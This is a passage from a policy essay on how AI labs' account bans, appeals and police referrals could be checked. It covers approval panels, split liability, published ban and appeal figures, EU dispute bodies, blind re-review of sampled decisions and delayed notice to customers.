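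A panel that approves everything may be worse than no panel, because the lab can point to the approvals when someone complains. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* similarly says that outside bodies evaluating AI systems are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" if they see only what the developer chooses to show. Panel members should therefore be able to open the preserved data themselves, within the limits of the application, instead of relying on a summary. The lab's critics could also plant flawed applications to test the panel, as an oversight body could do with surveillance warrants. If the panel kept approving them, the lab should replace its members or drop the sign-off requirement.

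Fixed terms and secure funding would also help members withstand public anger after they wrongly refuse a referral, though they would still face pressure to approve the next one.

**Blurred liability.** If the panel refuses a referral and the user kills someone, the lab will blame the panel, and the panel will say that it saw only what the lab sent. Staff at the lab may also stop thinking hard about borderline cases once someone else makes the final decision. Longpre and colleagues propose making universities responsible for misuse by the researchers they approve, but few organisations would accept responsibility for a possible epidemic. Splitting the responsibility would be more realistic. The lab would answer for its monitoring, for giving the panel all the evidence and for applying again when new facts emerged. The panel would answer for careless or dishonest decisions, but not for reasonable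 ones that turned out badly.

This fits the argument of Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. Courts may not agree, and a contract between a lab and its panel can't take away a victim's right to sue. The panel's records could also cause conflict. In Turner's framework, a company lawyer attends the review body's deliberations to keep them legally privileged, and the company can choose which ones to reveal. A lab would like this arrangement, but victims and wrongly accused customers would have reason to object if it hid the panel's reasoning from them.

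**The lab's right to choose its customers.** A private company can normally stop doing business with someone it distrusts. It would seem perverse to make a lab keep serving a customer whom its own staff believe is building a weapon just because an outside reviewer is less convinced, and the design doesn't require this. The lab can withhold dangerous answers from anyone, and it would accept the sign-off requirement by contract, perhaps because customers asked for it.

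The lab could still end a contract for ordinary commercial reasons, so if it couldn't persuade the panel, it might decline to renew instead. The contract could partly close this loophole by requiring 30 days' notice before the lab closes an account without the panel's approval, and by forbidding the lab to describe the customer to others as a misuser. The biotech firm would still lose its supplier, but it would have a month to find another.

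## What should appeals and public reports show?

Labs would issue warnings, automatic blocks and millions of ordinary bans without an outside panel's approval. Customers could therefore challenge these decisions only afterwards, and the public could judge them only from the figures that labs release. Those figures currently show that some bans are wrong, but not how many.

### What the labs publish now

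Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. Its page lists 11.4 million bans, the figure given in the Chinese news report and nearly eight times the total for the previous half-year.

| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
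| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. Its total combines bans for breaking its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on which countries may use Claude. A company that used the API to plan break-ins and a student who signed up from an unsupported country would each count as one ban.

Anthropic also made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Most came from matches with known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. For the previous half-year, the company counted 5,005 "pieces of content" instead of reports, so the two totals may not be comparable.

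OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no totals for bans, appeals or police referrals. It lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, although OpenAI says it may report the same user or image more than once. For the same period, the page lists 620 government requests for account details without content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies.

OpenAI's full reports on government requests are more useful because they also give the results. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

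Nothing comparable exists for referrals to the police. In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 in the third quarter. That is more than the 174 content and emergency requests it had received in the previous six months, so referrals may be the busier route to the police, yet OpenAI gives the least detail about them. Rijo notes that the post doesn't break the figure down by country, agency or kind of threat, or count the arrests that followed.

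OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots and gave links to two news stories. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. According to Rijo's summary, the authorities released him on 13 August after 54 days. If those dates are right, they detained him around 20 June, so OpenAI's referral must have come before the quarter it was meant to illustrate. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI sent investigators his questions without ChatGPT's answers. Those answers might have given context in his favour.

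OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and then another every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing any particular figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. The Community Safety Report would be a natural place to publish the number of pauses, but OpenAI hasn't said it will do so.

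### Why 11% is not an error rate

Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed. That isn't the share of all bans that were wrong, because about 96% of banned users never appealed. It also isn't the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent users who were banned, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many innocent users it has.

If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4%, would have been wrong. If only one in ten had appealed and all of those had won, the share would be 3.7%. Some innocent people also lose their appeals, and some guilty ones probably win. The true share could therefore be about what the published figures suggest, or several times higher.

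The reversal rate tripled between the two half-years, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. These totals are consistent with three explanations. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or there may have been a new group of users with good grounds for appeal, such as people the software had wrongly placed in a barred country.

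Anthropic also doesn't publish how many of the other 356,000 appeals it rejected or how many were still waiting. It says on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal, so the number still waiting may not be small.

Comparing overturn rates across companies doesn't help much. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that online platforms in the EU overturned around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested with them. Many of those decisions were about single posts. Someone whose harmless photograph was removed by a filter probably has a better case than someone whose account was banned for sending spam, so Anthropic's lower rate is not evidence that it is more careful.

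### How a business customer appeals

To appeal a decision effectively, the imagined biotech firm must know about it, know the reason for it, and be able to reach someone who can change it.

A customer banned by OpenAI can appeal through a link in the notice or an online form. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, any context about how the customer was using the service, and the dates of any suspected break-in. A firm whose credentials were stolen can point to unusual activity in its records, but a firm whose use OpenAI's software has misclassified will find it harder to appeal unless the notice identifies the requests that led to the ban. OpenAI sets no deadline for deciding appeals.

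Only someone logged in to the banned account can use Anthropic's appeal form. Anthropic handles disputed warnings by email, and its help page doesn't describe a separate route for API customers whose access the company has closed.

*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified forum post by alpinisme, describes an agricultural technology business where about 70 people woke up to suspension emails, each linking to a personal appeal form. They didn't realise at first that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation. The company's API keys still worked and Anthropic sent a renewal bill, but no administrator could view usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. Staff wondered whether they had been banned for discussing fertiliser too much.

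For an appeal to work for the biotech firm, the lab would first send a named contact a notice giving the rule, the dates and the end user's code. The firm could then ask the researcher's employer what the work was for. Someone who had not made the original decision would answer the appeal within, say, five working days, and the firm would keep its access to the more cautious model while it waited. The lab should also state in the notice whether it has named the firm to anyone else.

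### What outside appeal bodies have found in Europe

Under EU law, certified bodies settle disputes between users and online platforms. They have two years of experience with social media but don't handle private API traffic. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and platforms cover the costs. Eder and Russo work for one of the bodies, User Rights, so they have a stake in its success.

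Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where the platform supplied the content. It found for the user by default in more than 7,000 other cases, where the platform supplied nothing.

Disputes about suspended accounts went worst. Users sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible ones, but it received enough material to judge fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. Some platforms told the centre they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the user's profile text.

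An outside appeals body for AI customers would need a contractual right to the evidence. The centre asks only for the last post that led to the ban, but this body would need more. A lab may suspect the biotech firm because of a month of questions, none of which looks bad alone, and a reviewer who saw only the last question could not judge the decision.

Platforms also vary in how often they comply with appeal decisions. User Rights found that TikTok handled content in line with its decisions in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in around 13%. Appeals to Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and a small company that had built its product on one model might not survive a wait that long.

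The most encouraging result for labs is that platforms changed their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases, so User Rights didn't have to rule. When it opens a case, User Rights forwards the user's explanation and asks the platform to reconsider. A lab could cheaply do the same by sending a banned firm's explanation to a trained reviewer who had not worked on the case, which might reverse many mistaken bans at that stage.

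The EU's wider checks on AI companies also miss business customers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function and a few other products, but not the API. Anthropic reports only on certain features of its chat app. According to the letter, OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, so someone who reads only the data could overestimate how many people lost access.

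On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, a category with stricter duties. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think it is unsettled how far these duties extend from search to ordinary chat. The duties concern risks to society, such as harm to elections or public health, so an auditor could find OpenAI fully compliant without examining the case of a biotech firm it had wrongly banned.

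### Figures that would test escalation

A lab could publish a short set of figures for API customers, separate from those for its chat app. It could easily improve any one figure without treating anyone better, so the figures are most useful together.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A worrying result | How a lab could flatter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per human review | Flagged cases divided by cases a person read | A high number, with many automatic restrictions | Have staff skim more cases |
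| Share of reviews cleared | Reviews that led to no action, divided by all reviews | Nearly 100% in one field, such as virology | Send a token warning instead of clearing the customer |
| Bans of business customers | Closed organisations by reason and size, with the number of end users cut off | Much higher rates for small firms | Decline to renew contracts instead |
| Time to reversal | Median days from the ban to restored access, with the number of appeals still open | Weeks, or a growing backlog | Start the clock when the appeal arrives |
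| Referrals by type and outcome | Reports by kind of threat, what the lab sent and what the police found | Many reports that the police found groundless | Leave out cases with no known outcome |
| Blind re-review | Share of sampled decisions that outsiders would have made differently | More disagreement than outsiders have with each other | Choose the sample itself |

The invented lab from the base-rate example shows why no single figure is enough. Its staff read all 1,009 flagged cases, so it has one flag per review, and they cleared about 97%. A critic could call the classifier terrible, and the lab could reply that misusers are extremely rare and its staff are doing their job. If the staff had cleared only 10%, the classifier would be no more precise, but about 900 innocent customers would face a ban. The critic needs both the clearance rate and an independent estimate of how many clearances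 and bans were right.

Outcomes of referrals are harder to collect, because the police may never tell the lab what they found. The lab could ask them after six months and publish "unknown" as a category. A single arrest or closed case proves little, but many police visits to harmless people would be a good reason to raise the threshold for referral. The lab should also record whether it restored the account of anyone the police had cleared.

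Reporting small numbers can compromise customers' privacy. If a lab reported that it had referred one gene therapy company in a half-year, people in the industry might guess which. Reporting a range can prevent this, but a range that is too wide isn't informative. US rules let OpenAI report national security requests only in broad bands, and its entry for late 2025 is "0–249", which could mean none or more than all the other requests it received for content.

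### A blind second look

None of the lab's own counts can tell outsiders whether its judgments were right. For that, someone has to read the cases again.

The blind test suggested for OpenAI's June 2025 bans would also work for business customers. An auditor could mix 200 bans of business customers with 200 cases that the lab's reviewers dismissed and give them all to outside specialists. If the specialists would not have banned 20 of the 200 banned customers, the best estimate is that 10% of such bans were mistaken, with a range of roughly 6% to 15%. A lab that bans millions of accounts can afford a sample of that size. The auditor would need to draw it from the serious business cases, because a random sample of all 11.4 million bans might contain no API customers.

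Two specialists should read each case separately. If they disagree with each other in 15% of cases, a 15% rate of disagreement with the lab probably means that the written standard is vague, and is not evidence that the lab is careless.

Finding missed misusers is much harder. The invented lab's reviewers cleared about 981 customers, of whom on average 0.9 were misusers. A random sample of 100 would have only about a 9% chance of including a missed misuser. The auditor would do better to draw much of the sample from the cases that the classifier scored highest or the reviewers found most difficult. Even then, finding no misusers in the sample would be weak evidence that the reviewers had missed none.

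Blind re-review also requires the lab to keep the evidence, but the biotech firm would like its designs deleted as soon as a reviewer clears it. If the lab kept only a monthly sample for re-review, it could delete everything else on schedule. When a customer holds its own records, the auditor would need the customer's permission to see them, and a firm with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

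### What has to stay secret, and for how long

Labs have good reason to say little, since notice can tip off a misuser and a misuser can learn from a detailed explanation how to avoid the classifier. An attacker could open several accounts, ask different questions through each and see which accounts receive notices.

Both reasons are better arguments for delaying notice than for never giving it. American wiretap law normally requires that the people named in an order be notified within 90 days of the tap ending, unless a judge postpones the notice. A lab could likewise tell the firm about a human review soon after the review ends. If the firm itself was the suspect, the lab could wait 90 days, but would need an outsider's agreement to wait longer.

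The notice could give the dates, how much material staff read and the result. It would still reveal to an attacker that somebody had looked, but OpenAI already returns a specific error code when it suspects hacking, which gives faster and more precise feedback than a letter a month later.

A stronger objection is that notices would alarm innocent people. The hypothetical lab would have to tell about 980 cleared customers that a stranger had read their work, and some would leave. I think they should be free to leave, because someone read their work whether or not the lab told them.

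Publishing totals is much less risky. A misuser gains almost nothing from knowing that a lab's staff read 1,009 cases in six months and cleared 97% of them. Figures broken down by week and technique could reveal whether the lab had noticed a new jailbreak, so the lab could give those figures only to the auditor.

### What later checks can do that approval cannot

An auditor can spot a classifier that keeps flagging the same kind of innocent business, and can also examine steps that no panel approves, such as automatic cut-offs and decisions not to call the police. British inspectors, for example, found voluntary data arrangements that MI5 had never submitted for approval.

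An auditor can also learn afterwards that a customer had an ordinary explanation for their activity, but should not share such outcomes with the specialists doing a blind re-review.

Appeals and public reports can't undo the disclosure once a reviewer has seen the biotech firm's designs or the police have received a file, so they can't replace prior approval of searches and referrals.
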